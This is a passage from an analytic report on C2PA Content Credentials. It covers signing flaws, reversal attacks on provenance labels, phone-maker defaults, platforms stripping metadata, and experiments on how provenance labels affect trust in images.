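C2PA adopted some of the suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues in version 2.3 of its specification, in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. The team says version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of its remaining concerns. Revocation checks are still optional.

Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, describe version 2.3 more favorably. With that release, the conformance program began to define and enforce security levels for signing certificates. A checking tool can now distinguish a signature made in a well-protected environment from one made in a weak one, but the industry has not settled how to show viewers the difference.

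C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. An earlier C2PA white paper (2025) distinguishes specifications, which C2PA writes, from implementations, which companies build. C2PA could fairly use that distinction to answer the complaint about Nikon's firmware. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about revocation, because a tool that skips the revocation check is following the specification.

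A higher security level does not prevent AI images from carrying valid credentials either. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) published an AI image whose valid credential identified it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA currently defines.

### Reversal attacks

The Nikon signature made a synthetic image look authentic. A forger might also want to make a real image look synthetic, for example to discredit a photograph of a politician taking a bribe. Young and colleagues call both kinds of deception reversal attacks, and describe them as "sociotechnical" because they exploit how people read a label as well as the technology behind it.

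Young and colleagues describe how someone could make a real image look synthetic by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph. The tool accurately records that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform then reduces that record to a label such as "AI-generated", viewers may dismiss the whole photograph. Stronger cryptography would not help, because every statement in the manifest is accurate. Young and colleagues want checking tools to show which region changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible, so that viewers can see, for example, that the edit changed a patch of sky and not the politician in the photograph.

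The opposite attack uses a false record, such as a camera's signature attached to an AI image with a stolen key. To stop it, someone has to report the problem, the list of trusted signers has to change, and the checking tool has to apply that change. These defenses failed in the Nikon case. Young and colleagues admit that even a thorough tool will accept a false record if its list is out of date.

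Real images can also be mislabeled by accident. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) reported in October 2026 that Google's AI detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. Nobody seems to have attacked the detector, but the result for a politician whose real photo is labeled as AI is much the same as if someone had.

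### Showing the public only the strongest results

Microsoft's main answer to reversal attacks is to limit what public tools display. Young and colleagues considered a file that has a signed manifest, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint, with databases linking the three. They listed 60 combinations of results that a tool might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence, and all 20 came down to two situations:

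- The file has a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and its hash matches the file.
- The file has a watermark that leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

High confidence here means the file is the one the signer signed and the assertions are unchanged. If the watermark survives but the hash doesn't match, somebody has probably edited the file, and the public tool should not present the old record as if it still applied. Forensic investigators could still see these partial results, since they know how to weigh them against other evidence.

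This is a good policy for labels on AI images, because a company can sign each image on the closely guarded servers that generate it. It is less helpful for photographs. Young and colleagues find that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, because its owner has physical control of it and may be the attacker. They recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip where a device can handle keys out of reach of its other software. They would still show valid credentials from less secure devices, but in a way that discourages viewers from relying on them too much.

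The policy also gives no result for most files, which is right while few files have credentials. Young and colleagues expect that viewers may grow more skeptical of unsigned media as credentials spread. Tools might then need to state that they cannot establish a file's provenance, and viewers would need other evidence to judge it. Young and colleagues mention citizens who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. For these people, a result of "cannot be asserted" would be only slightly better than no result, which viewers would treat with suspicion.

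### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A tool that reads only the manifest may miss an invisible watermark that identifies the image as AI-generated. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines files that carry such a watermark alongside a valid manifest describing ordinary human editing. The manifest and the watermark are checked separately, and both checks pass. The manifest can be valid without mentioning AI because C2PA does not require a signer to disclose that AI made an image.

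The possible combinations are:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | Neither method gives any information. | The watermark alone points to AI. |
| **Valid manifest** | The manifest is the only evidence. | The two agree if the manifest discloses AI, and conflict if it doesn't. |

Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images and made versions of each for the different states, for a total of 2,000 test files. They made another 1,500 by compressing, cropping or simulating a screenshot of the watermarked images before signing them with the misleading manifest. A program that compared both signals classified all 3,500 files correctly.

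The perfect score shows that comparing the signals is easy, but not that the program can tell real photographs from fakes, because all 500 base images came from an AI generator, including the ones that stood in for authentic pictures. The researchers also signed the files with a certificate they had made themselves, so the manifests were valid but not trusted. To get a trusted signature on the same misleading record, a forger would need an approved program that allowed the omission.

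A viewer can't tell from a conflict which signal is misleading, either. A real photograph with a trivial AI edit might pick up a watermark from the editing tool, and a later manifest might not record it. Treating every conflict as proof of fabrication would then complete the reversal attack that Young and colleagues warn about. Still, a viewer is better off knowing about the conflict than seeing only a reassuring badge, and running both checks takes a platform little effort.

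### How much a valid signature supports

A valid signature shows only that someone who could use a particular private key signed the claim, and that the hashed bytes have not changed since. To attribute the signature to the product or organization named in a trusted certificate, a viewer must also assume that nobody else has the key and that the tool checked whether the certificate had been revoked.

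To conclude that a camera took the picture, a viewer must also assume that the camera signs only what its sensor captures, which was false of the Z6 III. Even if that assumption holds, the camera may have been pointing at a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 it does so only for still images. The check could expose a photograph of a monitor but not a staged scene, such as two actors pretending to fight.

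Less can go wrong when the signer is a publisher and the viewer only wants to know whether that publisher released the file. A broadcaster keeps its key on its own systems and has good reason to guard it, whereas whoever owns a camera also holds its key. The viewer still has to trust the broadcaster's editing. If the broadcaster cuts an interview so that a minister's answer appears to follow a different question, the signature will be valid, even on copies still circulating after a correction. But the minister can prove who released the misleading version, which is much harder with an unsigned clip.

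The more forgeries carry a valid camera signature, the less a signature should reassure a viewer. If 10% of photos are fabricated, and valid camera credentials appear on 0.22% of genuine photos and one in 10,000 fabrications, a million photos will include 1,980 genuine signed photos and 10 signed fakes. A signed photo then has a 0.5% chance of being fabricated, as calculated earlier. If the rate among fabrications rises to one in 1,000, there are 100 signed fakes, and the chance rises to almost 5%. At about one in 450, credentials are equally common on genuine and fabricated photos, so finding one is no evidence either way.

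As long as few honest photographers sign their photos, a fairly small number of forgeries can make a signature much weaker evidence that a photo is genuine. Wider adoption would help, because the same 100 fakes would matter much less among 450,000 signed genuine photos than among 1,980. Prompt revocation would also help, if tools checked for it. But when a whole camera model has the flaw, revocation also removes the credentials of its honest owners, and viewers have to judge their photos without credentials, as they already do with the large majority of photos.

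## Samsung, Google and the platforms: how credentials spread and where they are lost

Nikon aimed its signing service at professionals who had a reason to want it. Most people take photos on a phone and never look for a signing option, so the share of genuine photos with credentials depends largely on phone makers' default settings. Samsung and Google both added Content Credentials to their phones in 2025, with nearly opposite defaults.

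### What a missing credential means on each phone

Samsung's Galaxy S25, launched in January 2025, added credentials to a picture only if the owner edited it with AI. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) describes a test in which an unedited photo of a houseplant had no credential, while a photo of a tree had both a credential and a visible watermark because the tester had used Samsung's AI tool to remove lens flare.

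Google's Pixel 10, released later that year, signs every JPEG that its own camera app takes. According to IPTC, each picture carries a source type, which is "computational capture" for a plain photo and changes if the owner uses the phone's AI editing tools. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google signs every picture because, when companies label only AI pictures, people wrongly assume that unlabeled ones are real, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Google therefore wants to divide media into files that come with verifiable proof of how they were made and files that don't.

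Suppose a stranger sends a viewer a file straight from one of these phones, and the viewer thinks there is a 10% chance it is fabricated. Assume that half the fabrications made on either phone arrive with their AI label intact. On the Galaxy, no unedited photo has a credential, so a missing credential halves the odds of fabrication, and the viewer's estimate should fall to about 5%. On the Pixel, if 99% of genuine photos arrive signed, a missing credential multiplies the odds by 50, and the estimate should rise to about 85%.

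But the viewer has to know which phone the file came from, and usually has only the sender's word for it. A forger can claim that a fake came from a Galaxy, where a missing credential looks normal. PetaPixel similarly objects to Samsung's default because, if AI pictures have a tag and real photos don't, anyone who wants to deceive people gains by deleting the tag.

A Samsung credential is also poor evidence that a picture is fabricated, because an edit such as removing lens flare from a photo of a tree doesn't change what happened in front of the camera. Google's approach avoids that confusion, but it may lead viewers to treat "no proof" as "probably fake," just as they treated "no AI label" as "probably real."

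Samsung seems to have kept its default. In August 2025 it extended credentials for AI edits to all its phones and tablets running Android 15 and One UI 7, according to SamMobile (2025). For the 2026 model, 91mobiles' *Samsung Galaxy S26 and Buds4 Pro* still describes C2PA as a way to mark AI-generated content. In *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung’s selling tickets*, Hollister (2026) recounts telling Samsung executives that C2PA had failed to curb the spread of AI images. Won-Joon Choi, the chief operating officer of the mobile division, replied that it was still good enough for people who want to "validate that those pictures and videos are made by AI," but did not mention people who want to confirm that a photo is real.

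By contrast, the settings in Google's Pixel camera app stated by December 2026 that the phone adds credentials to videos as well as photos and that the feature is always on, according to TecStudio's *Pixel Camera 11.3 chega a celulares Pixel antigos com controles redesenhados* (2026). The new version of the app is also reaching older Pixels, but they might not sign their photos and videos. Google says signing started with the Pixel 10, and its design relies on that phone's processor.

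Always-on signing helps people who value their privacy in one way, because a missing credential can't mark them as having switched it off. But they depend on Google's design to keep a signature from identifying them. Lynch and Hanna report that each key signs only one image, so nobody can link two photos by comparing keys, and that Google's certificate authority checks the phone without asking for a user account. Google also promises not to log IP addresses that could connect a certificate to a person, though outsiders have to take that promise on trust.

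On older phones, Google Photos works much like Samsung's app. According to Google's help page as of November 2026, if a picture has no credential, the app adds one only when the user saves an AI edit. A parent who crops an old holiday photo gets an unsigned file, but gets a signed one after using AI to erase a passer-by. A shared family album could contain one unsigned photo from a 2021 phone that never signed anything and another from a Pixel 10 whose credential was lost, and a viewer could not tell from the missing credentials which photo had once been signed.

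### From the camera to the reader

Even if a phone or camera signs every photo, each later step can remove, replace or hide the credential. The press photographer's signed picture would typically go through editing software, a newsroom system, a content delivery network and a social platform.

Adobe's Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere support Content Credentials, according to IPTC in July 2026, so a photographer who uses them can keep the camera's record and add the edits to it. Google Photos does the same on phones, but it supports only versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard. C2PA released two more versions in the first four months of 2026, so a valid newer file may produce an error. Google also warns that the app doesn't always sign or maintain credentials when the phone is offline. If another company's software records an edit without specifying whether it used AI, Google Photos displays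 "May have been edited by AI tools," which could make people suspicious of a picture that someone only brightened.

The newsroom may then remove the camera's record on purpose. Few tools yet redact sensitive details well. Until more do, IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping," in which the newsroom strips every existing credential and signs the picture again, including only the information it is willing to vouch for. This keeps the photographer's details private, but readers lose the camera's signature and must rely on the newsroom's word that the picture came from a camera.

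A content management system, the software that runs a news site, often makes several copies of a picture for different screens, and each copy needs its own signature. The copies go to a content delivery network, a set of servers that store a site's files close to its readers. These networks may strip metadata when they process images. According to IPTC, publishers can configure most networks to keep it, but they have to know about the setting.

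What happens next depends on the platform. The table combines IPTC's July 2026 account with *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026).

| Platform | Finding | Effect on the credential |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | July 2026: reads the manifest on upload and labels the post if the manifest discloses AI | Viewers get an AI label |
| YouTube | July 2026: uses credentials to point out content "created with a camera" | Viewers get a camera label |
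| LinkedIn | July 2026: shows a pin that opens a summary of the record, but strips the manifest from the image it displays | Visible on LinkedIn, gone from a downloaded copy |
| Google Messages | September 2026: shows the record on Android if the user presses the picture and opens its details | Available, but only to people who look |

LinkedIn does more than most platforms, but anyone who downloads a picture from it and checks it independently will find no credentials. They have to trust LinkedIn's pin, and if they post the picture elsewhere, they pass on an unsigned file.

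Even when a file keeps its credentials, someone viewing it in an app that doesn't display them can't distinguish it from a file that has none. IPTC reports that web viewers normally don't see credentials unless they install a browser plug-in or visit one of the few sites that display them. Google Photos shows them in its phone apps but not in its web version. At first, people could see the Galaxy S25's credentials only in Samsung's Gallery app, according to Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025).

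When a label fails to appear, outsiders often can't tell which step failed. In February 2026, The Verge article *Samsung is slopping AI ads all over its social channels* reported that YouTube and Instagram had put no AI label of their own on a Samsung advertisement made with AI. Google, Meta and Samsung had all adopted C2PA. Perhaps the software that produced the advertisement never signed it, or a later export dropped the manifest, or the platforms received the manifest and didn't act on it.

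The losses compound. If the editing software, newsroom system, delivery network and platform each preserve 80% of credentials, only 41% get through all four. For 90% to get through, each has to preserve more than 97%.

### Why platforms strip metadata

Platforms had good reasons to remove metadata long before C2PA existed. A phone photo may be several megabytes, while a social feed needs a small copy that loads quickly. The software that makes these copies often writes only the picture into the new file, and much of it is older than Content Credentials. Removing metadata also protects users, because Exif data can include the coordinates of somebody's home, and many people who post photos don't know that. IPTC accepts that many tools remove metadata legitimately, and says that forcing credentials to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their files.

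To keep a photo's credentials valid after shrinking it, a platform has to sign a new manifest for each copy, as an editing program does. The smaller copy's pixels no longer match the hash that the camera signed, so if the platform attached the old manifest, a genuine photo would fail the check and look tampered with. Signing takes computing power and a certificate, and the new manifest adds data to files that the platform was trying to make smaller. Since a manifest may contain thumbnails of its own, it could even be larger than a tiny preview image.

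### How durable credentials recover a lost manifest

The Content Authenticity Initiative promotes "durable" credentials, which use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find a copy of the manifest in an online database after a platform has stripped the original from the file. The American, Australian, Canadian and British cyber-security agencies wrote in January 2025 that recent experiments had recovered credentials from printed pictures.

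But recovering the manifest doesn't always restore the proof. If the platform also resized the picture, as social platforms usually do, the hash won't match, and the viewer knows only that a similar picture once had this manifest. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with the manifest so that people can compare it with the picture they're viewing. They would notice if the manifest belonged to a different picture, but they could still miss a small, important change, such as a different number on a police officer's badge.

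Watermark and fingerprint checks also produce errors, and larger databases produce more wrong fingerprint matches. If a fingerprint wrongly matches one stored picture in 100 million, a search of a billion pictures will return about ten wrong matches. A missed watermark does less harm because it only leaves the file unsigned.

Secrecy is another limit. According to IPTC, anyone who knows how a watermark works can easily reverse-engineer it, so companies keep their methods secret. Adobe has published the specification of one watermark, TrustMark, but it protects only against accidental stripping. Because many secret systems are in use, a checking tool has to query every registered provider to find out whose mark, if any, a picture contains. Engineers have proposed adding an open watermark that identifies which private one to look for, but as of July 2026 this was not part of C2PA's main specification.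 Someone also has to pay for the databases. Google Photos does not read manifests stored outside the file, so recovering one through a watermark would not help someone who checks the picture there.

AI companies have begun to combine manifests with watermarks. Gemini adds both a manifest and Google's SynthID watermark to the images it generates, and OpenAI has announced that it will add SynthID to its images too. So evidence that an image is AI-generated may survive metadata stripping more often than camera signatures do.

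The more reliably a system restores credentials that were stripped by accident, the harder it is for people to deliberately remove a record that could endanger them. A witness who deletes a manifest before posting a video, for example, may not know that a watermark in the picture still leads to a stored copy. Designers could reduce the danger by storing only records that identify nobody, or by asking the user before adding a watermark.

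### Who pays for signing and who gains from it

In June 2025, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported that camera makers were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system while publishers were waiting for camera makers. Each had a sensible reason to wait. If 5% of photos have credentials and 5% of viewing happens on platforms that display them, a viewer will see a credential on about one photo in 400. If camera makers raise the first figure to 50% and platforms do nothing, the rate rises only to one in 40. If both figures reach 50%, it rises to one in four.

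Camera makers pay for secure chips, certificates and support in the hope of selling cameras to people who need to be believed. Nikon also suffered a very public failure in the process. Canon offers signing specifically to news organizations, while Sony now markets it to individual photographers and creators as well.

AI companies can probably sign pictures at the lowest cost, since they can sign each one on their own servers. Labels help them show regulators and the public that they disclose AI content, but customers don't always want them. In Hollister's account, a television reporter asked Samsung whether people could remove the AI watermark from a Christmas card. Drew Blackard, a senior vice president at Samsung America, answered that the company might allow it if customers really wanted it and Samsung could address authenticity in other ways.

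Publishers have to rebuild their production process to sign their media. Signing protects them against impostors mainly where readers can see the credential, and platforms largely control where it is shown.

Platforms have much more incentive to read credentials than to preserve them. Reading the manifest lets TikTok label AI posts automatically, without guessing. Preserving it would mean signing every resized copy, and much of the benefit would go to people who view the file elsewhere, perhaps on a competitor's site. That may explain why TikTok and LinkedIn began by using credentials within their own services. The main argument for going further is that users might prefer a platform where they can check what they see, but there is little evidence yet that they choose platforms that way.

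Google can adopt credentials without waiting for other companies. It makes the phone, the photo app, the messaging app and an AI image generator, issues the certificates and owns YouTube, so it gains directly when one of its products displays what another has signed. Most companies don't control so many of the steps. Samsung sells far more phones than Google and was the world's largest smartphone maker until 2025. Apple, which has overtaken it, has built a separate system for the iPhone 18 Pro, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports.

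### What the conformance program changed

One reason platforms hesitated was that they had no common way to decide whose signatures to accept. C2PA's conformance program addressed this, and a platform can now rely on C2PA's trust list instead of assessing every camera and piece of software itself. As of September 2025, according to Lynch and Hanna, a phone app could reach the program's highest security level only on Android, which gave Google a commercial reason to support strict rules.

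The program also made signing more complicated for publishers. A newspaper could once sign a manifest with a certificate in its own name. Now only an approved tool can sign the manifest, and the newspaper adds its name through an identity assertion with a second certificate. It can put its own software through the program, as IPTC did, or buy an approved product. IPTC listed seven such products for newsrooms in July 2026, but knew of only one, from Trufo, with built-in support for the arrangement it recommends. A large broadcaster can probably manage this, but a local paper with one part-time web developer may decide to wait.

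C2PA (2026) says that the program helps ensure that any product showing a Content Credentials badge "handles authenticity data accurately." That seems optimistic, because Golaszewski and colleagues found that the first version of the program had no security requirements for checking tools. The program has done more to establish who may sign than to ensure that viewers get a correct result.

### Membership and measured use

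The coalition's supporters can point to fast growth. The Content Authenticity Initiative had more than 4,000 members in January 2025, by the four agencies' count, and more than 6,000 by the end of that year, according to its *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. C2PA grew from more than 200 members to more than 400 between January 2025 and July 2026. C2PA also says that thousands of organizations implement the standard or contribute to it, and that platform features built on it let "millions of users" attach provenance to their media.

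None of these figures measures how many photos still carry a credential when someone views them. A company can join without signing any files or, as IPTC points out, sign files without joining. "Millions of users" describes how many people could attach credentials, but they may post most of their photos on platforms that remove those credentials. The best available measurement is still IPTC's crawl of news sites, which found manifests on 0.54% of images in November 2026.

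PetaPixel spent two weeks in 2025 testing a browser extension that displays credentials, and found it mostly useless because almost no photos online had any. It blamed the Content Authenticity Initiative for promoting AI labels instead of getting cameras to sign real photos. The Pixel 10 partly addressed that complaint a few months later. The Initiative reasonably says that open standards take a long time to spread, and it can name products that didn't exist two years ago. But it measures progress mostly by what companies have released, while PetaPixel looked for signed photos on ordinary web pages. The crawl suggests that PetaPixel's finding still largely held more than a year later.

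The Initiative could settle much of the disagreement by getting its members to publish figures such as the share of uploads that arrive with a valid manifest and the share of displayed copies that still have one. LinkedIn and TikTok already check files for credentials, so they should be able to count the credentials they find.

### Genuine media that will stay unsigned

Pictures that already exist can't be part of the future PetaPixel looks forward to, in which all real photos have credentials and nobody should trust a picture without one. The four agencies note that archives, libraries and museums hold billions of scanned images and recordings, and suggest that these institutions could add credentials to them. A signature added today to a scan of a 1940s photograph would show that a particular archive vouches for the scan, but not that nobody had altered the print beforehand. The agencies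 mention photographs from which people were removed under Stalin.

Older devices will also keep producing unsigned media for years, because people hold on to their phones or hand them down. The agencies warn that laboratories may have to replace microscopes before they can sign scientific images at the source, and that some organizations won't be able to buy signing cameras.

Screenshots lose provenance even on new phones, because they copy what is on the screen into a new file without the manifest. Someone who captures a threatening message before the sender deletes it has made a genuine record, and often the only one. A phone could sign its screenshots, but the signature would prove only that the screen showed those pixels, so a screenshot of a fake could carry a valid signature too.

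If archives, old devices and screenshots account for one in ten of the genuine pictures that people see, then at most 90% of genuine pictures can carry a camera's credential, even if every new device signs and every platform preserves the result. A viewer who initially puts the chance of fabrication at 10% should then raise that estimate to at most 53% when the credential is missing. The inference can be stronger for a photo that somebody says they took yesterday on a Pixel 10 and sent directly, since none of these exceptions should apply. A scan of a snapshot from a 1989 demonstration would lack a camera credential even if it were genuine, so the missing credential is not evidence of fabrication.

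## The 595-person experiment and later studies: whether provenance changes what viewers believe

A careful viewer could work out what a missing credential means from the share of genuine photos that have one, but most people scrolling through a feed won't. They see a small icon, or no icon, and form an impression within seconds. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how people respond, with 595 participants in the US and UK. C2PA funded the research, and two of the five researchers were from Adobe and one was from the BBC, but the results were mixed for the standard.

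Experiments like this can measure whether people notice a label, whether it changes what they believe, or whether it changes what they share. A label that does one of these may not do the others, and most of the evidence is about belief.

### How the experiment worked

Feng and colleagues built a mock Twitter feed with nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. Three posts were articles from international news outlets. The others came from the archive of Snopes, a fact-checking website, so the researchers knew where each picture came from. Every participant saw the same six posts about news and lifestyle, plus three about their own country.

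Five of the pictures matched their accompanying claims. Two were deceptive composites made from parts of different pictures. The other two were real pictures with false claims. One was a photo of a meteor passing over a volcano, with the claim that the meteor had fallen in, although it probably landed about 10 km away.

Participants rated every post twice. In the first round, they saw no provenance information and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with the claim about the picture and how much they trusted the picture to give them reliable information. They then saw a short illustrated guide to the provenance display and rated the same posts again, this time with an icon in the corner of each picture. Clicking the icon opened a panel that listed two or three steps in the picture's history and who had signed each one. For a composite, the panel also showed the original pictures.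 The researchers wrote these records themselves, based on Snopes's findings and the news articles' image credits.

For 52% of participants, every icon indicated a normal record. The others saw normal records on all but four posts. Two of those had an "incomplete" record, meaning somebody had edited the picture in software that didn't update the record, and two had an "invalid" record, meaning somebody had tampered with it. The researchers deliberately left these terms unexplained, because platforms often introduce new labels without a tutorial.

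The table gives the average change between the two rounds, in points on the five-point scale.

| What participants saw in the second round | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle composite | −0.75 | −0.92 |
| National composite | −0.65 | −0.82 |
| Honest pictures, in a feed with only normal records | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Honest pictures with normal records, in a feed that also had faulty ones | +0.19 | +0.20 |
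| Honest picture with an incomplete record | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Honest picture with an invalid record | −1.14 | −1.24 |

### Doubting fakes and doubting honest pictures

The records made people much less willing to believe the composites. Average agreement with the false claim about the lifestyle composite fell from 3.09, close to the midpoint, to about 2.2. For the national composites, which people had doubted more from the start, it fell from 2.60 to about 1.8. The correct answer was 1, "definitely disagree", so the records moved the averages roughly halfway there.

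This is a good result for provenance, but the panel could show the original pictures only because, in the researchers' scenario, the forger's software had recorded them and nobody had deleted the record. Every post in the second round had an icon, so the experiment didn't test how people would treat a composite with no record.

Faulty records greatly reduced belief in honest pictures. When the picture in a genuine news article had an invalid record, average agreement with a true claim about it fell from about 3.8 to 2.6, slightly on the disbelieving side of the scale. This drop was bigger than for either composite, even though the composites' panels showed how somebody had made the fake. An incomplete record, which might only mean that a picture editor had used older software, lowered agreement by 0.45.

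Each of these two results comes from a single news article. No participants rated the feed twice without provenance, so some of the change between rounds could come from taking a second look or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Comparing groups avoids this problem because feeds were assigned at random. Participants who saw the article with an invalid record lowered their agreement by 1.16 points more than those who saw the same article with a normal record. For the article with an incomplete record, the difference was 0.43 points. The faulty records therefore probably caused most of the drop in agreement.

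Genuine files sometimes fail checks, as the image from Arizona's Secretary of State did. If a platform marked that failure with a red icon, many people would probably doubt a genuine government image.

### Mistaking a bad record for a bad picture

Feng and colleagues explain the losses by distinguishing the credibility of a record from the credibility of a picture. A composite that a forger makes in software that supports the standard can carry a complete and valid record of the forgery, while a photojournalist's picture of a real event can end up with a faulty record after passing through an old editing program. Viewers who think the icon shows whether the picture is real will trust the forgery and doubt the photojournalist's picture.

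Many participants seem to have read the provenance information as a sign of whether the image could be trusted. One liked "the color change that indicated there could be a problem with the image", but the color referred only to the provenance data. Another wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something more condemning, such as "unreliable source". A third took Adobe's name in a record to mean that somebody had manipulated the picture, although Adobe software is standard in professional photography.

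Participants rated the picture as less accurate when its record was incomplete. Feng and colleagues had expected no change, because a gap in a record gives viewers no reason to suspect deception. Some doubt may be reasonable when a record is invalid, since whoever tampered with it may have wanted to deceive people.

Participants also rated their own understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5 on average. The researchers tried three icon designs and four names, including Content Credentials and Content History, and found no significant difference in belief or understanding. Several people asked for a traffic-light system of red, amber and green. Feng and colleagues suggest that early versions might do better without color until people have learned what the icon refers to. That seems right, although people who want a quick answer will probably make less use of a display that doesn't give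 one.

### Credentials on genuine news photos

A news organization that adds credentials to its own photos would mostly show normal records on honest pictures, which barely affected belief in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, with a much larger sample of 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway. Each participant saw previews of six articles, three from a source widely trusted in their country and three from a less trusted one. In the UK these were BBC News and The Sun.

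Participants saw either nothing or one of three labels under each photo. The table shows how much higher their ratings on seven-point scales were with each label than with none.

| Label under the photo | Trust in the news source | Credibility of its images |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Logo with source, date, place and a note on edits | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Full panel, including how the source verified the photo | +0.50 | +0.77 |

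The logo alone had very little effect, and in the US it didn't raise trust at all; people responded to the details. Less trusted sources gained slightly more than trusted ones, about 0.05 points more for each step up in detail.

This is encouraging for publishers, but it doesn't show that labels help people tell real photos from fake ones, because all the photos were ordinary stock or editorial pictures. The researchers also filled in some details themselves where the real ones weren't public, and participants saw a picture of a label with no signature to check, so they were reacting to a well-presented caption. A forger could type an equally detailed caption under a fabricated photo, and these results suggest that people would trust the photo more. The signature is useful only if the app displaying the label has verified it and people know the difference between a verified label and a typed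 caption.

In *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* (2024), BBC News Labs announced a limited trial of credentials on the BBC's live news site with the BBC Verify team. Many pictures reach the newsroom from devices that can't sign them, so the BBC signed a record of how its journalists had verified those images. A witness's unsigned picture could therefore reach readers with a credential based on the BBC's checks rather than on the witness's phone.

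The BBC's *Does provenance build trust?* reports that 1,200 people chose to answer three questions about the trial, and 83% of them said they trusted the media more after seeing the credentials. People who volunteer to answer questions about a new feature probably like it more than people who ignore it. The BBC's other quantitative research found a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some signs of an increase, including among people who don't use the BBC. Trattner and colleagues point out that the BBC studies were not peer reviewed and covered only one news brand. They found slightly larger gains in image credibility among a source's regular users, which is hard to reconcile with the BBC's emphasis on newcomers.

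Gojkovic, a BBC researcher quoted in Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, described provenance as an "equaliser". Participants initially trusted editorial images less than stock or user-generated ones, and provenance raised trust in the editorial images to a similar level. It added little when people already had more than medium trust in an image. Taken with Trattner and colleagues' results, this suggests that credentials raise trust most where people have doubts, which is useful to disreputable outlets as well as to honest but little-known ones.

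### The implied truth effect and its mirror image

Labels can also affect posts that don't have them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) argued that if fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume headlines without warnings have passed a check. Google cited this effect as its reason for signing every Pixel photo instead of only the AI-edited ones.

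The assumption is partly rational. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers put warnings on 15 of the false ones. Of the 85 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so a reader should think each of the 85 has a 59% chance of being true, up from 50%.

In 2017 Pennycook and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw six of the false headlines with a tag Facebook was then using, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by about 0.03. It also raised the perceived accuracy of untagged headlines by about 0.01, whether they were true or false. When the researchers asked some of these participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had checked and verified them.

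These effects are tiny, but false headlines are much easier to produce than to check. If both effects stayed the same size, tagging fewer than about a quarter of false headlines would increase total belief in them. But the implied truth effect would probably shrink as tags became rarer, so this is a reason to be cautious about warnings rather than to reject them.

Credentials on genuine photos reverse this arrangement. Suppose fact-checkers mark 15 of the 50 true headlines as true and leave the other 85 headlines unmarked. Only 35 of those 85 are true, so a reader should lower their estimate that an unmarked headline is true from 50% to 41%. If marks were as rare as Content Credentials are today, the correct adjustment would be close to zero, but people may not adjust correctly.

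Pennycook and colleagues tested the implied truth effect directly. No published experiment appears to have directly tested the reverse by marking some photos as authentic, leaving others unmarked, and measuring belief in the unmarked ones. The closest is Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, in which 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online decided which headlines they would consider sharing.

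One group saw no tags. Another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. A third saw those stamps and also a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines. Because the fact-checkers had supposedly checked the same share of true and false headlines, the third group could not infer from a missing stamp whether a headline was true. The researchers therefore predicted that the implied truth effect would disappear in that group.

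It did disappear, and even reversed slightly. The third group was less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps, with an odds ratio of 0.805. If 30% of people would share a headline in a feed with no stamps, about 26% of the third group would share it. So people seem to have penalized headlines merely for lacking a stamp that others had.

This suggests that unsigned photos could lose credibility beside signed ones. But a "TRUE" stamp means that a claim has been judged accurate, while a credential certifies only a file's history. The third group also saw "FALSE" stamps, which may have made them warier of everything. And the experiment measured willingness to share, which can change even when belief doesn't.

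Two other experiments show that people judge media partly by what surrounds it. In Feng and colleagues' study, pictures with a normal record gained about 0.09 points more in perceived accuracy if other posts in the feed had faulty records. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

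Some participants in the study by Trattner and colleagues saw one news source with labels on its photos and another without them. The researchers have shared the dataset, so someone may be able to check whether people rated the unlabeled source lower if they had already seen a labeled one.

### Experiments with AI labels

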